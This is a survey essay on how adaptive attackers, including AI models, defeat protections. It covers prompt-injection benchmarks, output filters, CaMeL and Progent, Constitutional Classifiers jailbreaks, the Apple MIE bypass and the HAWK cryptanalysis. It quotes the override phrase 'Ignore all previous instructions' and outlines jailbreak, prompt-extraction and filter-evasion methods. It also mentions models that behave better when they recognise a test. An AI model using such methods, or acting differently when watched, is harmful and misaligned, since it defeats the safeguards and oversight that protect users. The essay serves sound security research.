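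### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker can respond to failure. In each of 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an agent, reads the agent's reply and changes its approach. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time within 15 rounds.

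Some of that increase may come from repetition alone. An attacker with a 1 percent chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time without learning anything. Testing an attacker who makes 15 attempts but ignores the replies would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of adapting.

The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't respond more cautiously to repeated attempts. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at 8.3 and 11.1 percent, but in one scenario they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Claude and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with one attacking model can miss many successful attacks.

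### A filter with no recorded leaks

An ordinary program can check a model's output without using another model as a judge. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), a model's instructions contain three secret codes, and an attacking model tries to extract them. The attacker sends ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, and builds on the ones that work best.

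Protections that relied on the model's obedience looked effective at first. The prompt-sandwich defence leaked in only 0.4 percent of attacks during the first 25 rounds, and none of the leaks was serious, but in round 277 the attacker extracted almost everything. Instructions never to reveal credentials failed by round 49. A filter on incoming messages that combined fixed patterns with a language model failed by round 39.

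The output filter blocks any response containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which add up to 30,000.

The way the researchers counted leaks almost guarantees this result. Like the filter, the scoring program looked for exact pieces of the secret instructions, so the filter would have blocked nearly anything the program would have counted. If the model had paraphrased or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The attacker would have received no credit for such a response, so it had no reason to develop that approach. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss disguised leaks. They also tested no attacks that build up over a conversation. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of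 testing.

The test does support the narrower claim that if the filter works as described, no message can make it release an exact copy of a secret, because it doesn't follow instructions. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, which would prevent disguised leaks too.

### Limiting what the model can do

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It assumes that a model may obey an injection and limits what can happen as a result. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March invoice to the address in Dana's latest email:

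1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that will find the email, extract the address and send the invoice.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the steps and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending anything, it checks whether the rules allow an invoice to go to an address from that source.

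An injection in Dana's email might change the address, but it can't add a step that deletes files, because the first model wrote the plan before the email was opened.

Nasr and colleagues left designs like this out of their study because most of the attacks they had chosen would fail automatically, so their success rates don't apply to CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from CaMeL's designers. CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model, which excludes injections that only make a summary misleading. The designers also showed that information could leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stopped with an error. Bleichenbacher had used the same kind of clue against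 web servers. CaMeL is less suitable when the user wants the agent to do whatever an email asks, because the untrusted text then has to influence the plan.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a related protection that checks each action against a list of permitted tools and uses. Progent's check is an ordinary program, but a language model writes the rules and can update them as the agent works. The researchers wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the tests three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

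| Application | No protection, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The fall from 4.2 to 2.6 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker who knows about a protection can still use the standard attack. If the attacker uses the better attack for each application, the average is 4.8 percent. Narisetty and colleagues think their polite wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Workspace attacks failed even without Progent, so those results provide no information about Progent.

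The adapted attack was a single handwritten template. The researchers didn't use an automatic search or look for harm that the agent could do with permitted actions alone. Progent's designers had reported attack success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 percent under adaptive attacks on a stronger model, which provides some independent support. The protection also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent.

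These results give some reason to prefer a protection outside the model. An attacker who has completely deceived the model still has to get past a program that doesn't treat the message as instructions. But nobody has yet attacked Progent or CaMeL with nearly as much effort as Nasr and colleagues put into attacking their twelve defences.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A chatbot's harmful output may be the answer itself, so restricting its tools doesn't prevent a jailbreak. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters against jailbreaks. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language, and a language model uses the list to generate training examples for the filters. One filter checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

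Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its defence, meaning a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unprotected model and used 23.7 percent more computation. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

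In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The total effort was similar to that in the bounty. The outcome may have differed partly because the filters were less restrictive, though the questions and participants had also changed. Participants in both contests could send messages but had no copy of the filters to practise on.

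The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026. Attackers had got past the first version by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer, so the new filter judges each answer together with the question. A check of the model's internal values, which takes little computation, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. About 1,700 hours of attacks produced one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

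A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Like Bleichenbacher's attack, it needed only one bit of information per query, in this case whether the filter had flagged the message. It also triggered a great many flags, so an operator who watches for repeated flags could catch the attacker even if the final message would pass the filter.

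### Safeguards and test results for recent models

Anthropic still relies on classifiers for its most capable public models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses. The company also limits who can attack Mythos, the less restricted version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

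A useful test of prompt injection shows how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, showing that adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the rates would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The lower observed rates suggest that some of the attackers' goals were much harder to reach than others. Even so, the single-attempt figure greatly understates the risk from someone who can send a hundred emails.

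Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It also warns that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

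## How far the comparison between software and AI models holds

Attackers bypassed protections for language models by reworking existing attacks, much as they had done with StackGuard and kBouncer. Several researchers have drawn analogies between computer security and AI and based advice on them. How good that advice is depends on what else the two fields have in common.

### Jailbreaks and buffer overflows

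In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando compares jailbreak research with research on buffer overflows. After the 1996 tutorial on smashing the stack, the papers that mattered introduced a new way to exploit such bugs, like return-into-libc, or a protection, like canaries. Academics didn't write hundreds of papers that each described another overflow. But jailbreak researchers keep publishing small improvements on known methods, often a new fictional scenario in which the model answers a forbidden question. Rando asks them to look for new kinds of failure, and notes that people testing protections still use the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors.

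This is reasonable advice about what to publish, but following it when choosing what to test would be a mistake. The attacks that bypassed twelve language-model protections in 2025 used existing ideas, and a designer who tried only new kinds of attack would have missed them. The continued use of GCG may also mean that many people still test protections with this 2023 attack without adapting it.

### Instructions and data

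Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection with memory corruption in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*. In the PDF viewer, part of a document's title ends up as an address that the processor follows. Similarly, a chatbot may follow a user's text as if it came from the developer. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. They conclude that defenders can't win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data, and should change the environment instead. Programmers can do this by switching to a language such as Rust or Go, which rules out most memory errors.

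Safety training has also been compared to attempts to secure internet routing. Network operators tell one another which addresses they can reach, but the original system had no way to verify these claims, so engineers have had to add checks to a running network. Developers likewise first train a model to predict text and only later train it to refuse harmful requests. The later training can't cover every input the model can process, so the model might answer a forbidden question if the user translates it or encodes it as letters and digits. The analogy explains why gaps are likely but doesn't help much with closing them, because engineers know what a secure routing system should check, whereas nobody can list the right response to every possible message.

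Security professionals often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers with a database command that includes whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data even if it contains a command.

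David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A language model has no separate place for data and predicts the next token from a single sequence. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to give instructions priority, but this only makes the model less likely to mistake data for instructions. David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary programs. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by Willison (2026), supports the objection. They found that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from text supplied by a user.

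The history of memory protection suggests that attackers could still do harm even if a system firmly separated instructions from data. When non-executable memory stopped attackers from running code they had injected, they used return-oriented programming to reuse code already in memory. Similarly, an email that can't add steps to a CaMeL agent's plan can still change where an invoice is sent. Tests of such a system should therefore look for harm that an attacker can do through the permitted steps.

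### What counts as success

Testers can check directly whether an exploit for a PDF viewer starts a program or an altered photo changes a classifier's answer, but with a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

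Testers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, but many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, and the tester then records the attack as a failure. A designer who filters the model's output with something similar to the judge will get a nearly perfect score, as with the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it.

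Prompt injection is closer to ordinary software in this respect. Google's testers only had to check whether Gemini had sent out the passport number.

### Patching and retraining

A programmer can fix the viewer by adding a length check, and other programmers can read the new line and see why it works. A language model has no such line to change, so its developer can instead train it on the attack or add a filter. But training on old attacks may do little against new ones, as Google found with Gemini 2.5.

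Software makers also choose poor fixes. *Security Mindset*, a forum post by someone with over 20 years in computer security, describes an organisation whose website let attackers plant scripts in its pages. The tester reported the same flaw in the same form every year, because each time the organisation had only added a more complicated filter against the latest attack. The correct fix was to encode text before displaying it, so that a browser wouldn't run it as a script. Language models have no equivalent fix yet. According to the post, the software industry saw a great many of these attacks before people understood the right solution. This is a reason to collect even dull jailbreaks, although Rando would rather people stopped writing papers about them.

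Retraining also makes more work for testers. A length check affects one function, so they can concentrate on that. Further training can change how a model responds to inputs unrelated to the attack, so testers have to repeat earlier tests. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, and Rando and colleagues note that outsiders may then not know which version they tested. But a company can add a filter for every user at once, which the makers of memory chips can't do.

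### Finding attacks automatically

In ordinary software, a tester can run a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Programs can also find adversarial images, and they do it better than people. For language models, however, Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that people still found better attacks than programs did.

Because of this, testers lost a useful check from image research, which is that an attack with no limits should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the check doesn't work for language models because automatic attacks often failed even when the model was unprotected and the attacker had no limits. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues' search always succeeded against an unprotected agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the check works again for that model, but not for GPT-5 Mini.

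### How small a failure rate is small enough?

*Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) compares the attack success rates that different fields regard as state of the art. Carlini's *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* gives a version of this comparison that includes the rate at which each field considers a design broken.

| Field | Attacker's chance against a good design | Broken at |
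|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 2⁻¹²⁸ (1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸) | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² (1 in 4.3 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (always) |

These round numbers are illustrative. A 2⁻¹²⁷ chance is no practical danger, but a cipher that is half as strong as its designers claimed has a flaw they didn't know about, and someone may find a way to make it worse. The threshold for computer systems is more practical. If the figures are chances per guess and the attacker makes 150 guesses a second, as Shacham and colleagues did against Apache, an attack would take on average about 11 months at 2⁻³² and about two hours at 2⁻²⁰.

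For a classifier, "1 in 2" is better read as the share of pictures on which an attack works than as the chance that each guess succeeds. An attacker who can choose the picture will choose one that works, so the practical difference from the other fields is larger than it appears in the table. Carlini also describes the field as "crypto pre-Shannon". Shannon gave cryptographers a definition of security that covered every attack, whereas designers of classifiers mostly work with a limit on pixel changes that only roughly matches human vision.

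The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on how often attackers can try and how much harm one success does. A spam filter that misses 1 percent of spam is useful, but an agent that obeys 1 percent of malicious emails will obey about 10,000 out of a million, and one could be enough to empty a bank account. Some researchers think several imperfect safeguards together may be good enough, a view that Rando and colleagues report without endorsing. This view is most plausible where the operator can spot repeated attempts and block the sender.

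Very low failure rates are expensive even in ordinary software. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year and has around four bugs, or 0.01 per thousand lines. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines, it would have 6,000 to 20,000.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research on attacking machine learning has concentrated on the wrong kind of attacker. Real attackers seldom have a copy of the model, and they have methods that take less effort than projected gradient descent (PGD).

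The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company whose deep-learning program detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the program could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that were decades old.

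Gradients may be of little use to someone attacking a system like Facebook's spam detector. The detector has four layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques, and few messages reach the bottom layer, where deep learning helps most. Its response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer gets little usable feedback.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solutions last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. Apruzzese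 and colleagues want threat models based on the money and work an attack takes, and they see value in protections that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because most attackers have limited knowledge.

Other researchers have made similar arguments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as real-world, some of which academics had staged, and argues that measures outside machine learning could largely prevent such attacks. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks using only a model's answers work less well on real cloud services than published figures suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can neither inspect nor freely query. If these arguments are right, a company that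 spends a year hardening its detector against gradient-based attacks may be neglecting the older methods that criminals use.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients. A finished phishing page seldom reveals how its maker arrived at it.

Attackers can also find many of the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes and keep the best ones. Evans describes such an experiment on 500 malicious PDF files. A program altered the files at random, partly by inserting pieces of harmless documents. It ran each variant in Adobe Reader to check that the attack still worked, and kept the variants that the detector scored as least suspicious. One particular insertion was enough to get 162 of the files past the detector. Hiding the detector's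 score didn't solve the problem, because a yes-or-no answer was enough to guide the search.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Microsoft trained its Bing assistant not to reveal its instructions, but a user got them by asking what was written at the beginning of the document. Attackers may not need the target's details, because text that GCG finds using one model's gradients often works on other models. They can develop an attack on a model they have downloaded and use it against one they can't inspect. Carlini and colleagues accept that a protection may depend on a secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A model's design, unlike an encryption key, fails the first condition because replacing it may mean training another model.

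The two sides disagree less than the title of Apruzzese's paper suggests. A phisher who keeps trying variants until a page gets through is an adaptive attacker, and so were the contest teams. Apruzzese objects to assuming that attackers can see a model's internal numbers, but that objection doesn't justify testing with a fixed set of old attacks.

Assuming that attackers have limited knowledge suits a spam filter or network detector that runs on the owner's machines and gives little feedback, especially if each successful attack does little harm and the owner can update the system quickly. Worst-case assumptions suit a model that anyone can download, a product that attackers can buy and practise on, or a system in which one successful attack would be a disaster. A hosted chatbot falls between these cases because outsiders don't have the model but get an immediate answer to every message.

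The purpose of the test also matters. *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) distinguishes between general robustness, robustness to worst-case attacks, and robustness to practical attacks. A test that gives the attacker full access may be a good way to find out how badly the model can fail, even if it doesn't predict next month's phishing attacks well.

### Attack tests as evidence about accidents

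Attack tests may also help predict unintended failures. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that random events won't either. The logic is sound, since if no permitted input causes a failure, a randomly chosen one won't.

*Adversarial attacks and optimal control* discusses Zillow, an American property company that bought houses at prices it had estimated. If the houses on offer had been a random selection, the risk of complete failure would have shrunk exponentially as Zillow bought more of them. But sellers knew things about their houses that Zillow didn't, and could choose to sell when its estimate was too high.

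A low worst-case error rate implies a low rate of accidents, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of either than it seems. To limit the rate of accidents, a tester needs an upper bound on the worst-case error rate, which a certificate gives but an attack doesn't. Even a valid bound may be far above the error rate in ordinary use. For example, the best network in RobustBench's main ranking gets about 25 percent of photos wrong under attack but only 6.4 percent otherwise.

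Accidents can also involve inputs that the test didn't allow the attacker to use. A limit of 8/255 per pixel doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens, and Carlini treats such natural changes as a separate problem in his talk. Similarly, testing whether an injected email can make an agent send out a passport number doesn't show whether the agent will delete the wrong folder after misreading an honest request.

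The argument also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams-King and colleagues compare AI models with malware that does nothing harmful when it detects that it is running on a simulated computer, which analysts use to study malware. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual.

A protection against attackers can make accidental mistakes more common. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* objects that most proposed protections for classifiers make them less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a robust network is 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photos, the average loss Bunzel found, and misclassifies 25 percent of the photos attackers have altered, while the ordinary network misclassifies all of those. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 9 percent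 of the photos. If a mistake caused by an attacker does more damage than an accidental one, the robust network is worth using even when attackers have altered a smaller share.

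## AI models as the adaptive attacker, 2025 and 2026

Carlini and Wagner needed less than half a day to get each of four exploits past kBouncer, but both were experts. Most evidence about how well protections resist adaptive attacks comes from skilled people who attacked a protection for a certain time and either bypassed it or gave up. In 2025 and 2026, language models began to do a large part of that work.

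### Memory tags

Apple released Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and also built it into Macs with the M5 processor. MIE relies on memory tagging. When a program asks for a block of memory, the system attaches a small number, called a tag, to both the block and the pointer the program receives. The processor compares the two tags every time the program uses the pointer. If they differ, the system stops the program at once.

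Suppose the PDF viewer keeps a document's title in a block with tag 5, and the next block has tag 9. If the title is too long, it runs into the second block through a pointer tagged 5. The tags don't match, so the viewer stops before the first stray byte does any damage. The system also gives a block a new tag when it reuses the memory. This catches use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using a pointer to memory it has already given back.

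Arm, which designed the underlying technology, gave each tag four bits, so there are only 16 values. An attacker who guesses has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and a wrong guess crashes the target. An attacker who can learn the tag doesn't have to guess. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes three ways to learn or predict tags and what Apple did about each. One uses tiny timing differences, which researchers had already exploited to bypass tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Apple also rejected a setting that reports mismatches with a delay, because the delay would give attackers a gap to exploit, as in Return Flow Guard.

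### How Apple tested it

Apple wanted to make the spyware associated with governments "immensely more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". Such spyware uses an exploit chain, a series of exploits that each give the attacker more access. A chain can cost millions of dollars.

Apple's attack team worked on Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. It took exploit chains that real attackers had used and tried to make them work despite MIE. Apple's engineers considered this test "not sufficient", because those attackers had never faced MIE and would adapt to it. The team also picked recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive MIE and listed every way of exploiting them. It could not restore any of the old chains, even by swapping in new bugs.

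This test was much more demanding than the ones the designers of StackGuard and kBouncer ran. But Apple didn't say how large the team was or how long it spent on each chain, so outsiders can't tell how much work an attack would take. Apple also said that MIE doesn't catch an overflow inside a single block. If the viewer keeps the title in the same block as the variable that lets a document start other programs, an overlong title can change that variable while the tags still match. Apple considers such bugs extremely rare.

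### A bypass in less than a week

The security firm Calif announced the first public bypass of MIE on a Mac in May 2026. Bruce Dang had found two bugs on 25 April with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not open to the public. Dion Blazakis, who had published JIT spraying in 2010, joined the firm on 27 April, and Josh Maine built the tools. By 1 May the team had a working exploit that let a program running under an ordinary user account take full control of an M5 Mac.

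*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described the bugs in July, after Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. Both were in the code that connects a Mac to a file server. In one, the kernel (the core of the operating system) used the server's reply to determine what type of record it was handling, so a malicious server could make it treat an ordinary number as a memory address. In the other, the kernel set aside a large buffer without clearing it, accepted an empty reply, and then gave the program the whole buffer, including whatever the memory had held before.

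Neither bug is an overflow or a use-after-free. In the second, the kernel reads its own buffer through a valid pointer, so there is no tag mismatch to detect. Tags show whether a pointer belongs to a block, but not whether the program should write a particular value there or disclose its contents. The exploit also altered only data. It never redirected the program, so it didn't have to forge the signatures that Apple's processors check on return addresses. Control-flow integrity doesn't detect such attacks for the same reason.

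Apple's claim was about cost, so the bypass does not refute it. Calif itself wrote that MIE was "never meant to be hacker-proof". Less than a week is very little time to bypass a protection that took five years to build, but Calif did not report how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without MIE. The exploit also starts from a program already running on the computer. Spyware has to get into a phone from outside, so the exploit could supply only part of the kind of chain that worried Apple. Apple has fixed both bugs, so the next attacker needs new ones that can be exploited despite MIE.

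AI models make such bugs cheaper to find. According to Calif, Mythos Preview found the two bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, while getting past MIE took human expertise. MIE works partly as a filter that makes most bugs useless. Suppose one kernel bug in 50 remains exploitable. An expert who finds a bug every two weeks will need about 100 weeks, on average, to find a usable one. With a model that finds one every two hours, the search takes about 100 hours. MIE filters out the same share of bugs in both cases, but the delay it causes falls from two years to four days. (The numbers are invented, but Calif did report 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July.)

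### The same bugs with an open model

Calif invited others to build their own exploits from the published bugs. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) is an account by an AI agent that spent 43 working hours on the problem. The agent ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It read and changed small amounts of kernel memory, and after nine different restarts it worked out where address randomization had put the kernel. It did not get full control. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but still gave it useful advice, such as "that's a dead end, look at the crash logs".

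The result is hard to interpret because the agent attacked a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real M5 Mac. To finish, it needed an address that the second bug is more likely to reveal on a busy physical Mac than on a virtual machine with little in its memory. That made the agent's target harder than Calif's in one respect. But it may have been easier in another, because the account lists four active protections, including address randomization and signed pointers, and memory tagging is not one of them. The attempt is good evidence that a freely available model can make substantial progress with known kernel bugs, but not that it can get past MIE.

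### Breaking published classifiers unaided

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can break a protection by itself, as Carlini broke Sabre. An agent receives the code for an image classifier's protection and the paper that proposed it, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. A computer scores the attack by counting how many of the images the classifier gets wrong.

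To build the benchmark, the researchers searched 612,495 papers and chose 211 that described sufficiently different protections and came with code. They could get the code to run for only 46. The usual problems were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Some published protections may have escaped adaptive attacks because getting them to run is tedious, but agents can do that work.

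The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers, plus 24 tidy versions of known protections that Google had published as exercises for a course. The first two rows of the table are from March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues added the other two in the conference version a few months later.

| Attacker | Real protections broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
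| Best early agent on real code | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real protections. A test of only exercises would not have shown most of that improvement. The latest published scores are well over a year old, so current models can probably break many more real protections.

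Published attacks already existed for some of the protections, and the models might have seen them in training. This probably didn't raise the early scores much, since giving an agent the paper describing the attack hardly helped it. The researchers caution that they may have simplified some protections, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original protection is broken.

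More recent work automates the design of attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that were given more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models, proposed new ones, tested them within a fixed computing budget and built on the results. Their new methods outperformed all the existing ones in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Agents that weren't given the earlier methods did much worse, so published attacks help automated attackers too.

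### HAWK

In 2026, an AI model found a weakness in the signature scheme HAWK using ideas that its designers mostly knew already, whereas the attack that broke SIKE used a theorem that few cryptographers knew.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had passed two years of expert review in a NIST contest. A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it. HAWK starts from a very regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions, and disguises it with a secret transformation. To recover the key, an attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice matches the original.

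The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether anyone could find one efficiently. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

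The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, but they have only about half the effective key strength their designers claimed. Doubling the key size would restore the strength, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. Its designers withdrew it from the contest a day after the announcement.

Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and check the attack. The one researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped to organise the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

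People had already come close to finding the same attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, who counts three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one small step was missing. Another person reached similar results later that week. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, agrees that HAWK's team knew most of the ingredients.

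The reviewers were therefore limited more by time than by a lack of ideas. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), says he thinks the model simply applied known tools much more thoroughly. He adds that too few people have worked on the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

The $100,000 covers only the use of the model, not the researcher's pay or the cost of attempts on other ciphers, some of which produced only small improvements. The cost also depends on how hard the tester pushes. In a parallel project on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, the first runs ended with Claude reporting that "there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it several times to aim higher, it made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though still far too slow to use.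 A tester who accepted the first answer would have overestimated the weakened cipher's security.

### Old ratings and cheap labour

A protection's rating in expert time goes out of date when AI models can do the experts' work quickly and cheaply, even if the protection itself hasn't changed. Suppose two specialists needed three weeks to bypass a protection in 2022. Its designer could reasonably expect most criminals not to bother. If a model can now do the same work over a weekend for a few hundred dollars, someone has to test the protection again before anyone relies on the old rating.

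AI models reduce the work of finding a first bypass, and may reduce the work of reusing it even more, because adapting an exploit to the next target is more routine. This matters most for protections that mainly make attacks tedious, such as CFI and the secret Rowhammer protection in DDR5 memory. Attacking them means studying one program after another, or one manufacturer's chips after another, which looks well suited to automation.

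Protections that depend on a random secret lose less of their strength when the attacker uses an AI model. An attacker who has to guess a memory layout still needs as many attempts as before, and the server responds no faster to each one. But a model may find a second bug that reveals the secret.

One alternative is to rate protections in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak an AI model reliably. In July 2026 the estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An attacker can compare a dollar figure with the expected gain more easily than a number of expert days. But each estimate needs a date, because next year's models may do the same work for much less money.

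### Defenders can run the same attackers

Defenders can use these models too, even before a product is on sale. TechRadar reports that Anthropic gave a handful of technology companies access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could secure their systems before others had similar tools. The HAWK attack came before anyone depended on HAWK, and Anthropic had shown it to the designers in June. The security blog ironPeak reports that Apple credited Calif, Claude and Anthropic with finding a separate kernel bug, which it fixed in macOS 26.5.

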